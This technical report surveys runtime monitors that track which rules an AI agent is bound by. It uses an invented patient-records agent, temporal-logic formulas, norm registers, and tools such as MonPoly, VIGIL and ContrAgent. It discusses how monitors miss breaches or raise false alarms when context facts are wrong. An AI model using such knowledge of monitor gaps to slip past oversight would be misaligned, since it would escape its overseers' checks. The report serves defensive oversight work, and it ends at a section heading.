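# Runtime monitors that track which rules an AI agent is currently bound by

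## What the monitor has to track

Runtime monitoring checks a program while it runs by comparing what it does with written requirements. In this report, the programs are AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes such an agent as a system in which a large language model picks and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robot movements. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as a request to look up a customer, send an e-mail or change a database entry.

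Engineers can read less of an agent's "program" before it runs than they can of ordinary software because, as Barke and Murali (2026) argue in *Agents as Software*, it is scattered across prompts, tools, memories and policies, some of which the agent may rewrite as it runs. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) write in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* that the same deployment can therefore comply with data protection law in one conversation and break it in the next, with no change in code, prompt or model weights.

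The rules that bind an agent often change as it works, which makes a monitor harder to build. Some rules begin to apply and others stop when the agent takes on a new role, turns to a client in another jurisdiction or reaches a later stage of its task. Role, jurisdiction and task stage are part of the context, meaning the facts that determine which rules apply. Most current guardrails do not track these changes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reviews six lines of work on runtime guardrails and finds that all of them use standing, handwritten constraints without modeling how far the task has progressed.

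### Events, traces and monitors

A monitor works from a trace, which is the sequence of events recorded so far in the run. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives each event five parts: an identifier, the source that reported it, a kind, a time stamp and some data. C-Trace, which Kahani and colleagues built to check agents against European data-protection law, has six kinds of event: user message, assistant message, tool call, tool result, consent and erasure request.

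Much depends on which events the monitor records and how it classifies them. In C-Trace, a consent event can come only from the application's own consent mechanism, such as an explicit opt-in. If a user writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", that is recorded only as a user message. Similarly, Ferrando does not count a model's statement that an action has approval as evidence of approval. Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. If the monitor holds back a tool call and refuses it, the attempt belongs in the audit history, but the call has had no effect on the outside world.

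Some events can be logged in more than one order without falsifying the record, and the choice can determine whether a monitor finds a violation. Barke and Murali describe an agent that acquires a resource and then hands the work on it to a sub-agent. One log of this run may place the parent's release of the resource before the sub-agent starts, and another may place it after the sub-agent finishes. Under a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between, the first log is clean and the second shows a violation.

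The monitor is a program outside the agent that reads the trace and produces a verdict for each rule. In Ferrando's definition, it has a set of internal states *Q*, a starting state, a transition function δ and a verdict function λ. When a new event σ arrives, the monitor moves from state *q* to *q′* = δ(*q*, σ) and outputs λ(*q′*). The state is the monitor's only memory, so it has to record a change in the agent's role at nine o'clock if that change still matters at noon.

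The monitor's verdict on a rule can be satisfied, violated or undecided. "Undecided" is common because, as the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) explain, the monitor has only the beginning of a run that continues. It cannot report a ban as satisfied while the agent could still do the banned thing.

### Five rules for patient records

Take an invented agent that handles patient records for a group of clinics. It can open invoices and clinical notes, send records and write letters. Five rules govern it:

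- **R1.** In the billing role, do not open clinical notes.
- **R2.** For patients in region A, do not send a record outside the group without consent for that recipient.
- **R3.** After sending a record in breach of R2, tell the privacy officer within 72 hours.
- **R4.** In a declared emergency, an agent in the care role may send without consent.
- **R5.** At the release stage, a clinician must sign off each letter before it goes out.

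The research literature calls such rules norms. R1 and R2 are prohibitions, R3 and R5 are obligations, and R4 is a permission. Deontic logic, the logic of these notions, usually takes obligation as basic and defines the other two from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains. If O*p* means "*p* is obligatory", then *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* holds (not *p* is obligatory), and *p* is permitted when ¬O¬*p* holds (not *p* isn't obligatory).

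Under these definitions, two rules in the list conflict. Let *s* stand for sending a region A patient's record to an outside hospital without consent. R2 gives O¬*s*, but in an emergency R4 gives its negation, ¬O¬*s*. Both cannot hold, and R4 is plainly meant to override R2. An agent cannot violate R4, because R4 is a permission, but the monitor still needs it to determine whether sending the record violates R2.

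R3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because the agent has broken another one. *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments* (Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, 2008) uses the example of parking, where one must park legally and anyone who parks illegally must pay a fine. Contracts contain many such clauses, but working systems tend to leave them out. Kahani and colleagues put breach notification outside the scope of C-Trace, which monitors one session at a time. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in Rego and Cedar, two languages companies use to write access policies. Both can allow or deny an action, but neither has a construct for a duty that follows from an allowed action, such as logging access to a regulated dataset within 60 seconds. The policy author has to write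 a separate rule that checks for the log entry.

### In force and obeyed

For each rule, the monitor must determine whether the rule binds the agent now (the in-force question) and whether the agent is complying with it (the compliance question).

Whether a rule is in force is a separate question from whether the agent is following it. Obligations, unlike necessities, can be violated (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and violating a rule does not by itself end it. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (Modgil, Oren and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the duty to drive on the left. The duty is in force for as long as the agent is driving, but it can alternate between fulfilled and violated as the car changes sides. The paper therefore requires a monitor to report when a rule comes into force and when it lapses, as well as when an agent violates it. Oren and colleagues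 give each rule one condition that activates it, one that ends it, and an independent one that identifies a violation.

Here is one working day of the patient-records agent. The patient lives in region A, and the consent register is empty.

| | Event (Monday) | In force afterwards | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00. The scheduling software puts the agent in the billing role and assigns it the patient. | R1, R2 | R1 and R2 undecided |
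| 2 | 09:30. The scheduling software moves the agent to the care role. | R2 | R1 satisfied for the billing period; R2 undecided |
| 3 | 09:35. The agent opens the patient's clinical notes. | R2 | R2 undecided |
| 4 | 10:00. The agent sends the record to an outside laboratory. | R2, R3 | R2 violated; R3 undecided |
| 5 | 11:00. The clinic declares an emergency. | R3, R4 | R3 undecided |
| 6 | 11:05. The agent sends the record to an outside hospital. | R3, R4 | No new breach; R3 undecided |
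| 7 | 13:00. The clinic ends the emergency. | R2, R3 | Breach at event 4 stands; R2 undecided for further sendings; R3 undecided |
| 8 | 15:00. The task enters the release stage. | R2, R3, R5 | As before; R5 undecided |

Events 4 and 6 are the same kind of action, and both lack the same consent. The laboratory sending is a breach and the hospital sending is not, only because of the declaration at 11:00. Event 3 would have broken R1 if it had happened half an hour earlier. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) notes, for agents in military staff work, that a single action rarely breaks obligations of this sort. A filter that looks at each tool call alone cannot tell events 4 and 6 apart.

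The emergency does not cancel R3, since the emergency began after the sending. R3 stays undecided until the agent tells the privacy officer or until 10:00 on Thursday, whichever comes first. If the agent reports in time, R3 is satisfied and ends, but the breach of R2 remains on the record.

If the monitor had blocked the call at event 4, no record would have left the group and R3 would never have come into force. But the attempt would still be in the history, and the monitor Ferrando describes enters a permanent state of violation after one forbidden attempt. If the system blocks whenever such a monitor reports a violation, it will keep refusing later requests, including lawful ones. Here it would have blocked the emergency transmission to the hospital.

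One line in the table depends on how R2 is written. As it stands, the patient's region switches R2 on, and consent is part of what R2 requires. A drafter could instead write R2 so that consent for a recipient switches it off for that recipient. The verdict on each sending would be the same, but the list of rules in force would differ.

### One wrong fact

If the patient registry holds an old address in region B, the monitor leaves R2 off the list. It then doesn't flag event 4, R3 never starts, and on Thursday morning there is no report that the privacy officer hasn't been notified. The compliance check works correctly, but it checks the agent against the wrong rules.

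The monitor can also report a breach that did not happen. If the declaration at 11:00 never reaches the trace, the monitor treats event 6 as a second breach of R2 and starts a second 72-hour duty that the agent does not have. An error is harder to notice when the verdict is still correct. If the patient had consented to the laboratory, event 4 would have been lawful under either address, and the monitor would have been right to let it pass, but only by luck. The number of correct verdicts can therefore overstate how well a monitor tracks the context.

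When a monitor's verdicts lead to penalties, false alarms and missed breaches both do harm. Modgil and colleagues give the example of a buyer's finance department that owes a supplier money. If the monitor relies on the supplier to report payment, the supplier can withhold the report and have the department penalised for a debt it has paid. If a message from the department is enough, the department can send the message without paying. Either risk gives one of the parties a reason not to join the arrangement. Modgil and colleagues propose that the parties agree beforehand which observations count as fulfilment or violation, and which observer they trust to report them.

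*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 language models find the applicable rules and how well they apply them. It used 240 problems in areas such as taxation, procurement and cybersecurity, with the facts of each case spread over several files. The best score was 62.47% when models had to identify the applicable rules and how they depend on one another, and 60.43% when they were given the correct rules and only had to produce the answer. When models had to do both, scores ranged from 26.97% to 55.29%.

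Each of the 11 models had a lower average score when it had to find the rules itself than when it was given them, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. The gap varied a lot by subject. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model in the test, it was negligible in taxation (86.42% with the rules supplied, 85.89% without) and large in procurement (43.14% against 26.92%). The agents were solving fixed cases, which is easier than handling a run in which the rules change midway. The results support treating finding the rules and applying them as separate jobs, but they also show that a perfect list of applicable rules would leave most of the errors.

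### What, who and how

*Monitoring norms*, a 2018 survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith that covers work from sociology to software engineering, defines norm monitoring as determining whether an individual adheres to a set of norms. This definition concerns compliance and takes the set of norms as given. The survey sorts the field by what a monitor observes, who does the monitoring and how.

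A monitor may observe events or states of the world, and its input may be anything from raw sensor data to high-level messages. Some monitors have access to an agent's internal reasoning, while others observe only its outward behaviour. A mechanism inside the agent, other agents or a separate program may do the monitoring, and several monitors may share the work. The survey lists many methods, including finite-state machines, event calculus and deontic logic, and each has drawbacks. For example, a finite-state machine built from temporal formulas can grow exponentially with the size of those formulas. The patient-records monitor is a single external program that reads high-level events and has no access to the agent's reasoning.

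Dastani and colleagues also complain that most designs for multi-agent systems include a monitor in the diagram but seldom build it. This has changed for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules on these agents. One study of household agents reported 65.37% fewer unsafe actions with monitoring. But the guarantees Dantas and colleagues found cover only single steps or short horizons, and R3 alone runs for three days.

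Four bodies of work offer ways to keep the list of rules in force up to date. Runtime verification expresses role, place and stage in temporal formulas, which are statements about the order and timing of events, and turns the formulas into a monitor. Research on normative multi-agent systems, including that of Modgil and colleagues, keeps a register in which each rule switches on and off as its conditions start and stop holding. Deontic logic, in the defeasible form used in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), works out at each step which rules prevail, and ordinary rules can be overridden by contrary evidence. Language-model judging gives a model the written rules and the record and has it decide which rules apply. The models that *SafePyramid* (2026) tested on this task often applied exceptions that the context ruled out.

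## Writing role, place and stage into temporal formulas

Runtime verification does without a separate list of rules in force. The agent's role at noon depends only on which role change came last, and the same goes for the patient's region, the task stage and the emergency. If the log contains the events that set these facts, a rule can refer to its context by referring to earlier events. One formula can then state both when the rule applies and what it requires:

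```
ALWAYS (action AND context IMPLIES requirement)
```

The action has to meet the requirement only when the context is true. Otherwise, the formula is true whatever the agent does. The monitor doesn't need to determine first whether the rule is in force, because the compliance check includes that test.

Security rules have long taken this form. In *Monitoring security policies with metric first-order temporal logic*, Basin, Klaedtke and Müller (2010) wrote formulas for "Chinese Wall" policies, which stop an adviser who has read one company's files from reading a competitor's, and for separation of duty, under which the person who requests a payment may not also approve it. In both cases the context is only what somebody did earlier. The approach also covers privacy law. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime* reports that an earlier algorithm from the same group can check stored logs against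 all the privacy requirements of HIPAA and GLBA, the US laws on health and financial data.

### Operators for past and future

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The patient-records rules need four of them:

- ALWAYS *f*: *f* holds now and at every later event.
- EVENTUALLY *f*: *f* holds now or at some later event.
- ONCE *f*: *f* holds now or held at some earlier event.
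- *f* SINCE *g*: *g* held at some event up to now, and *f* has held at every event after that one, including the present one.

Formulas track context mainly with the SINCE operator. *Monitoring the GDPR*, by Arfelt, Basin and Debois, shows how SINCE differs from ONCE in handling consent under the EU's data protection law. The paper's first formula lets an organisation use a person's data if that person has ONCE consented or the organisation has another legal ground. But people may withdraw consent, and ONCE stays true after they do. The second formula therefore replaces the ONCE condition with "NOT revoke SINCE consent", which turns false when the person revokes consent and true again if they consent anew.

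Plain LTL can record that a consent occurred but not whose it was, unless the drafter invents a separate proposition for every patient. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables for people, records and recipients, and it puts time bounds on the operators. Arfelt and colleagues write the right of access, slightly simplified, as follows:

```
access_request(d) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d] grant_access(d)
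```

The variable *d* ensures that the person who gets access is the one who asked for it, and the bracket allows 30 days to grant it. Because *d* has no quantifier, the formula covers everyone who makes a request.

### R1, R2 and R5 as formulas

Suppose the log records an "enter" and a "leave" event for every role, stage and emergency. The move at 09:30 then leaves the billing role and enters the care role. Let in(x) be short for "NOT leave(x) SINCE enter(x)". R1, the ban on opening clinical notes in the billing role, becomes:

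```
ALWAYS (open_notes(p) IMPLIES NOT in(billing))
```

R2 requires consent before a region A patient's record leaves the group. Let lives(p, A) mean that the registry has placed patient *p* in region A and has not moved the patient since, and let outside(q) mean that recipient *q* is outside the group:

```
ALWAYS (send(p, q) AND outside(q) AND lives(p, A)
        IMPLIES (NOT revoke(p, q) SINCE consent(p, q))
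                OR (in(care) AND in(emergency)))
```

Both variables have to match, so a patient's consent to the laboratory doesn't cover the hospital or another patient's record. The last line is R4, the emergency permission, which has no formula of its own and appears here as an exception.

R5 requires a clinician's sign-off before a letter goes out:

```
ALWAYS (post(l) AND in(release)
        IMPLIES EXISTS c. ONCE (clinician(c) AND sign_off(c, l)))
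```

The "EXISTS c" is easy to leave out. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a similar mistake with MonPoly, a program that checks logs against MFOTL formulas. In its example, some manager must approve each report within six days of publication. If the formula leaves the manager as a free variable, MonPoly cannot monitor it, because no particular manager is responsible for a missing approval.

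Writing R5 as a formula also settles questions that the English version leaves open. This formula accepts a sign-off from before the release stage, and it accepts a letter edited after the clinician signed it. A clinic that wants to exclude the second case can write "NOT edit(l) SINCE sign_off(c, l)" in place of ONCE.

All three formulas refer only to events up to the action, so the monitor can judge a tool call while it is still pending. Hublet, Basin and Krstić rely on this in *Enforcing the GDPR*, where their system prevents violations as well as detecting them. They also sort events by what the system may do about them. It may suppress a use of data or cause an erasure, but it can only observe a consent, because if it could cause one, it could make any use of data lawful by logging a consent that nobody gave.

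R3, the duty to tell the privacy officer within 72 hours, looks forward and needs EVENTUALLY with a bound. (Logicians disagree about whether such a formula captures an obligation or only a pattern of events.)

### From a formula to a state machine

For formulas without variables or clock times, a standard procedure produces the monitor automatically. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, summarise it:

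1. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy the formula.
2. Find the states from which the automaton can still accept some infinite trace, and make these the accepting states of an ordinary automaton for finite traces. It now accepts every beginning that could still turn out well.
3. Make this automaton deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state.
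4. Do the same for the negation of the formula. The second automaton accepts every beginning that could still turn out badly.
5. Run the two side by side. If the first one rejects the trace so far, the verdict is violated. If the second one rejects it, the verdict is satisfied. If both accept it, the verdict is undecided.

R2 reduces to a small state machine if we fix one patient, who lives in region A throughout, and one outside recipient, for whom consent never arrives. Only the agent's role and the emergency status can then change. The machine has five states: *N* (neither care role nor emergency), *C* (care role only), *E* (emergency only), *CE* (both) and *V* (violated). Role changes and emergency declarations move it among the first four. Sending the record moves it from *N*, *C* or *E* to *V*, but does not change the state if it is in *CE*. No event leads out of *V*. The verdict is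 violated in *V* and undecided everywhere else.

Since R2 has variables for the patient and the recipient, the monitor needs a copy of the machine for each pair. Here are the copies for the laboratory and the hospital, run over the example trace:

| | Event (Monday) | Laboratory | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Start | *N*, undecided | *N*, undecided |
| 1 | 09:00. Billing role | *N*, undecided | *N*, undecided |
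| 2 | 09:30. Care role | *C*, undecided | *C*, undecided |
| 3 | 09:35. Opens clinical notes | *C*, undecided | *C*, undecided |
| 4 | 10:00. Sends record to laboratory | *V*, violated | *C*, undecided |
| 5 | 11:00. Emergency begins | *V*, violated | *CE*, undecided |
| 6 | 11:05. Sends record to hospital | *V*, violated | *CE*, undecided |
| 7 | 13:00. Emergency ends | *V*, violated | *C*, undecided |
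| 8 | 15:00. Release stage | *V*, violated | *C*, undecided |

The two sendings get different verdicts because the machine is in a different state when each one arrives. After 13:00 the hospital copy is back in *C*, and another sending to the hospital would be a breach.

The laboratory copy can't leave *V*, so it cannot register a second unlawful sending on Tuesday, which is a drawback because each breach of R2 starts a new 72-hour duty under R3. MonPoly instead takes the negation of the rule, without the outer ALWAYS, and reports every event at which the negation is true, together with the values that make it true. In one example from Basin and colleagues, a bank forbids withdrawals totalling more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and the tool outputs the day, her name and the total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in two withdrawals 40 days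 apart, so the tool reports nothing.

The machine has only five states because region and consent stay fixed. If they could change too, it would need 17 states, and each further on-off fact would roughly double the number. MonPoly stores a table of matching values for each part of the formula and updates the tables as events arrive, so it avoids listing states.

### Undecided for now, or for ever

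In this procedure, "satisfied" means that every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, and "violated" means that none does. A satisfied or violated verdict is therefore permanent, as Bollig proves. The definition assumes that the monitor has seen every relevant event so far and lacks only the future. (Missing past events are a separate source of doubt.)

R1, R2 and R5 are what Bollig calls safety properties, meaning that any trace that breaks one has a finite beginning after which nothing can repair it. A monitor for such a rule can report a violation but normally can't report success. To mark R1 as satisfied for the billing period at 09:30, as the table in the previous section does, the drafter has to write a formula for a single period, "NOT open_notes UNTIL leave(billing)", and start a new monitor for it whenever the agent enters the role. The formula is satisfied when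 the agent leaves the role without having opened the notes. It is a co-safety property, meaning that a finite beginning of the trace can establish it permanently.

Some formulas never get either verdict. One example is "ALWAYS EVENTUALLY recheck", which requires the agent to keep rechecking the consent register for as long as it runs. No finite trace can violate this rule, because the agent may still recheck later, and none can satisfy it, because the agent may later stop rechecking. Bollig therefore classifies the formula as non-monitorable. "Every request for access eventually gets an answer" has the same problem when it has no deadline. With a 30-day limit, the monitor can report a violation once a request has gone unanswered for 30 days.

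MonPoly enforces this discipline by rejecting formulas whose future operators have no upper bound. If the operators are bounded, it waits until it has read the events it needs. In R3, the deadline passes at 10:00 on Thursday, but a monitor that advances only when an event arrives will not report the breach until the next event. To get the alarm on time, whoever runs the monitor has to add regular clock events to the trace.

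Ferrando and Cardoso argue against discarding every formula for which some runs make a verdict impossible. In their example, a later event can satisfy the formula if the run begins with one event, but no verdict is possible if it begins with another. They search the state machine for states from which it can't reach any verdict, and let the monitor stop when it enters one, to save memory and computing power on robots. For the clinics, the stop would also be a useful warning that this rule is no longer being checked.

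### VIGIL and ContrAgent

Two designs from 2026 apply these ideas to language-model agents. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from third parties. It intercepts each tool call before the call takes effect and converts the run so far into typed events, each with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and a limited extract of the output. A language model drafts formal rules from the skill's written specification, using only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. Deterministic code then produces the verdict.

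VIGIL's rule language has six ready-made forms, which would cover patient-records rules like these:

| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The event never happens | Never delete a record |
| Precedence | The event happens only after another | Post letter *x* only after a sign-off of letter *x* |
| Response | Another event follows at some point | Log each emergency sending afterwards |
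| Bounded response | Another event follows within a set number of events | Log it within the next five events |
| Resolution | The last event of its kind is resolved by the end of the run | The last draft of the letter passes a check |
| Until | After a trigger, an event stays forbidden until another occurs | After entering the billing role, do not open notes until leaving it (R1) |

For anything else, a drafter can combine "always", "at some earlier point" and "at some later point" directly. The bounds count events rather than hours, so R3's 72 hours has no direct equivalent.

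As in MFOTL, a variable can tie two steps to the same value. Li and colleagues illustrate this with software that finds moving objects in dashcam video. The agent estimates the camera's own motion, skips the required validation of that estimate, uses it to compute an image mask, and then validates the mask. A validation of the wrong file could satisfy a rule that required only some earlier validation. VIGIL's rule requires a validation of the same estimate that the next step uses, and no such event exists.

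VIGIL checks whether a run breaks a rule by giving the rule and the facts of the trace to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. If they cannot, the run breaks the rule. The solver then returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts, which identifies the offending call. VIGIL blocks the call if it breaks a ban or lacks a precondition. When the run ends, VIGIL checks any duties that are still open.

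*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that splits each rule into an assumption, which states what the agent's surroundings must provide, and a guarantee, which states what the agent must do in return. In the paper's example, a policy service must supply valid authorisation data, and the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a breach by the agent.

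Both parts are formulas in a version of LTL for finite traces. They are built from simple tests on the current call and the session, such as whether an argument matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission or whether a context key has a certain value. With a key for the role, R1 shortens to "ALWAYS (role = billing IMPLIES NOT open_notes)". The formula now reads the role from a stored value instead of working it out from past events with SINCE, so the surrounding software has to keep that value up to date.

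ContrAgent keeps only the part of each formula that remains to be met and rewrites it at each event, instead of converting the formula into an automaton, as is possible in principle. The computation needed for each check therefore does not grow with the length of the trace, but ContrAgent may report a violation somewhat later than when it first became unavoidable.

When ContrAgent rejects a call, it also removes the call from the monitored trace so that, unlike in Ferrando's design, a blocked attempt doesn't leave the monitor permanently in violation. If a duty is still open when the session ends, the monitor first prompts the agent to perform it, then reports a failure if the agent does not. This suits a confirmation message after a refund better than R3. If the session ended on Monday evening, a version of R3 without its deadline would count as violated with more than two days left to report.

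### Gains and costs

A formula means the same thing regardless of who reads it or which model the agent runs on. If a hospital disputes Monday's verdict, the clinics can replay the log. As Xiao and colleagues stress, the same trace always yields the same verdict and identifies the same contract.

The checking program is also reusable, since MonPoly needs only a new formula to monitor a new rule. Its developers have used it on phone data at Nokia and on Google logs with more than 26 billion events. MonPoly can also compute sums and counts, which plain LTL lacks. *SoK* (2026) notes that LTL therefore has no natural way to state a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window. Because many rules depend on one engine, an error in it would be serious, but the engine can be checked once for all of them. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Schneider,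 Basin and colleagues, proves a monitor correct with a proof assistant. WhyMon, the tool in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, outputs each verdict with a proof that a separate verified program can check.

These guarantees apply only after the formula is written, and Dantas and colleagues regard writing it as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

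Exceptions make the writing harder because the drafter has to put each one into every formula it affects. R4 has to appear in R2 and also in the trigger of R3, which fires only on a breach of R2. If the drafter leaves it out of R3, the lawful sending to the hospital at 11:05 wrongly starts a reporting duty. If the clinics then adopt ten more rules about sending records, a shared definition of "emergency exception" saves typing, but someone still has to decide for each rule whether an emergency suspends it. ContrAgent can expose some forgotten exceptions as conflicts by testing whether all the contracts in its library can hold at the same time. Policies can also get very large. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification (2024)* cites a study of a distributed web platform whose formulas had over 1,000 binary operators and needed very careful engineering.

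Changing a rule is hard for a different reason, namely that the monitor's state contains only what the old formula needed. The simple remedy is to run the whole log through a new monitor, but this takes time and only works if somebody kept the log. In *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) ask when a new monitor can instead reuse the old one's state. They study monitors built as a tree, with a small tester for each part of the formula.

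Hublet and colleagues give the example of a registry that must notify people of certain actions within 30 days, until the law shortens the limit to 15. The monitor can always switch to the shorter limit, because it has been tracking the time since each unreported action up to 30 days. Switching from 15 days to 30 can fail, because a monitor that stops counting at 15 days can't distinguish an action 16 days old from one 29 days old. The researchers prove that a program can decide, for any pair of formulas in the past-looking logic they study, whether the switch is possible. This problem is PSPACE-complete without time bounds and EXPSPACE-complete with bounds in whole time units, so in the worst case the known methods may need time that grows exponentially or worse with the size of the formulas.

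Suppose that from Tuesday a new regulation requires two clinicians to sign each of the clinics' letters. If the monitor for R5 has stored only whether each letter has a signature, someone has to check the log to find out which of Monday's letters already have two.

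## Keeping a register of rules that switch on and off

A monitor built from formulas reports a missed deadline under R3 once the 72 hours are over. While the duty is still open, the monitor records it only in its internal tables, and its output doesn't remind the agent to write to the privacy officer. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, who study groups of autonomous programs under shared rules, want the monitor to store each rule as an object with its own status. Alvarez-Napagao (2015) argues in *Bringing social reality to Multiagent and Service architectures* that monitoring has to make the agents themselves aware of which rules apply to them and whether they are complying.

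Modgil and colleagues require monitors to report when rules come into and go out of force because these reports affect how agents behave. An agent is more likely to comply with a rule if it knows that the rule applies, and a sanction can deter only an agent that knows about it. The monitor should therefore also inform agents of the sanctions they risk.

### The five fields of a rule

Modgil and colleagues describe every rule with five fields. R1 and R3 look like this:

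| Field | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation (not to open notes) | Obligation |
| Activation condition | The agent enters the billing role | The agent sends a record in breach of R2 at time *T* |
| Required state | The agent is not opening clinical notes | The agent reported this sending within 72 hours of *T*, or the 72 hours are not over |
| Addressee | The agent | The agent |
| Expiration condition | The agent leaves the billing role | The agent has reported this sending |

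The type is either obligation or permission, because the model treats a ban as an obligation not to act. A permission such as R4 also gets an entry, and the monitor records whether the agent has used it.

The activation condition brings the rule into force. It can contain variables, such as the patient, the recipient and the time *T*, and the monitor fills them in from the event that meets the condition.

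The required state is what the addressee must bring about or maintain. In R3 it includes the words "or the 72 hours are not over" because without them the agent would be in violation from the moment the duty began.

A rule can apply to more than one party. In the paper's purchasing example, a supplier notifies a buyer that goods are in stock. Within seven days, either the buyer must cancel the order, or the buyer must accept it and the finance department must pay.

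The expiration condition ends the rule, and the purchasing example shows why it needs its own field. The duty lapses if the supplier goes bankrupt. If the drafter put this exception in the activation condition, it would apply only to a bankruptcy before the notification, so a bankruptcy on the third day would leave the duty in force. An expiration condition ends the duty whenever the bankruptcy happens. R2 also needs an expiration condition, for a patient who moves from region A to region B while the agent is working on the file.

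The drafter of R3 has to decide what happens after a missed deadline. The purchasing duty expires after seven days whether or not anybody has paid. If R3 expired too, after 72 hours, the register would show no remaining duty on Thursday afternoon, although the clinics presumably still want the report. The version in the table stays in force, and counts as violated, until the agent reports.

### The life cycle

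The monitor turns these fields into a transition network, a state machine with five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Each rule starts as abstract. When an event meets the activation condition, the monitor copies the network, fills in the variables and moves the copy to "activated". The original stays abstract so that the rule can be activated again.

The copy then moves to "violated" or "not violated", depending on whether the required state holds. It can switch between the two until the expiration condition moves it to "expired". If it expires from "not violated", the monitor reports the duty as fulfilled. Until then, the verdict on a copy marked "not violated" is undecided.

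The monitor checks its networks each time a message arrives from an observer. It first looks for abstract rules to activate, then goes through the copies already in force. It checks each copy for violation before expiry, because one event can cause both. Modgil and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic warden who finds a car parked on a yellow line and must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving. A warden who leaves without doing either breaks the duty and also ends it. A monitor that checked for expiry first would record the duty as fulfilled.

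Each arrow in the network is labelled with the observation that triggers it, so the monitor can also report the immediate reason for a change of status, though not the deeper cause. For example, it can report that a workshop missed a repair deadline but not that a supplier had run out of parts.

Modgil and colleagues tried the design on a simulated contract between an engine manufacturer and a repair workshop. The contract included a duty to repair engines within seven days, a ban on buying parts from one supplier and a permission to buy them from another. Four scripted scenarios covered a timely repair, a missed one, a forbidden order and a permitted order, and the monitor reported the change of status in each. This shows that the mechanism works, but a test with three rules and scripted messages is little evidence of how it would perform with thousands of open duties.

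### Achieving something once and keeping it up

R3 is an achievement duty, because the agent has to bring something about once. R1 is a maintenance duty, because the agent has to keep something true for as long as it is in the billing role. Both use the same network, but a maintenance duty can return from "violated" to "not violated", as when the driver in the earlier example goes back to the left side of the road. An achievement duty with a deadline, such as submitting a report on time, stays violated once the agent misses the deadline.

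The last status of a maintenance duty can therefore be misleading. If a driver spends ten minutes on the wrong side, moves back and then parks, the entry's status is "not violated" when it expires, so the monitor reports the duty as fulfilled. The monitor sends a notice when the violation occurs, so the clinics would have to keep these notices as well as each entry's final status.

Because an entry can return to an earlier state, a register can also record repeated breaches of R2, which the state machine could not record. This works if the drafter writes R2's required state as "the agent is not now sending this record outside the group without consent". The entry then goes back to "not violated" after the first breach and can record a second. If the drafter writes "the agent has never sent this record", the entry gets stuck after the first breach, as the state machine did.

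### Two breaches, two duties

Suppose the agent sends the record to the laboratory again at 16:00 on Tuesday, still without consent. R3 now has two copies in force, each with its own deadline. After each event, the register reads:

| Event | Duty to report Monday's sending | Duty to report Tuesday's sending |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:00. Agent sends the record | Not violated, due Thu 10:00 | None |
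| Tue 16:00. Agent sends it again | Not violated, due Thu 10:00 | Not violated, due Fri 16:00 |
| Wed 09:00. Agent reports Tuesday's sending | Not violated, due Thu 10:00 | Expired, fulfilled |
| Thu 10:01. Clock event | Violated, still in force | Expired, fulfilled |
| Thu 15:00. Agent reports Monday's sending | Expired, violated | Expired, fulfilled |

With only one entry for R3, the monitor would lose track of Monday's unreported sending if it closed the entry on Wednesday. If it instead moved the deadline to Friday when the second breach occurred, it would miss Thursday's violation. Separate entries require precise reports. If the agent writes only "I sent a record without consent", the monitor cannot tell which of the two duties the report fulfils.

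Logicians have had trouble with repeated breaches too. Mellema and Dignum (2022) explain in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* that earlier logics of this kind recorded only whether a situation was in violation or, at best, which rule the agent had broken, so a second breach of the same rule added no information. Their logic labels each violation with the time it occurred. In their example, a person who litters in a plaza must pick up the litter, and a second rule imposes a fine if the person leaves without doing so. Each can thrown on the ground creates a new violation and activates the second rule again.

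But their definition of obligation does not allow two duties under the same rule to be open at once with different deadlines. In their logic, for example, a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until the tenant has paid May's or its deadline has passed. The register above holds two such duties from Tuesday afternoon to Wednesday morning, so a monitor for R3 needs the separate copies that Modgil and colleagues use, or something equivalent.

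### Rules that create duties

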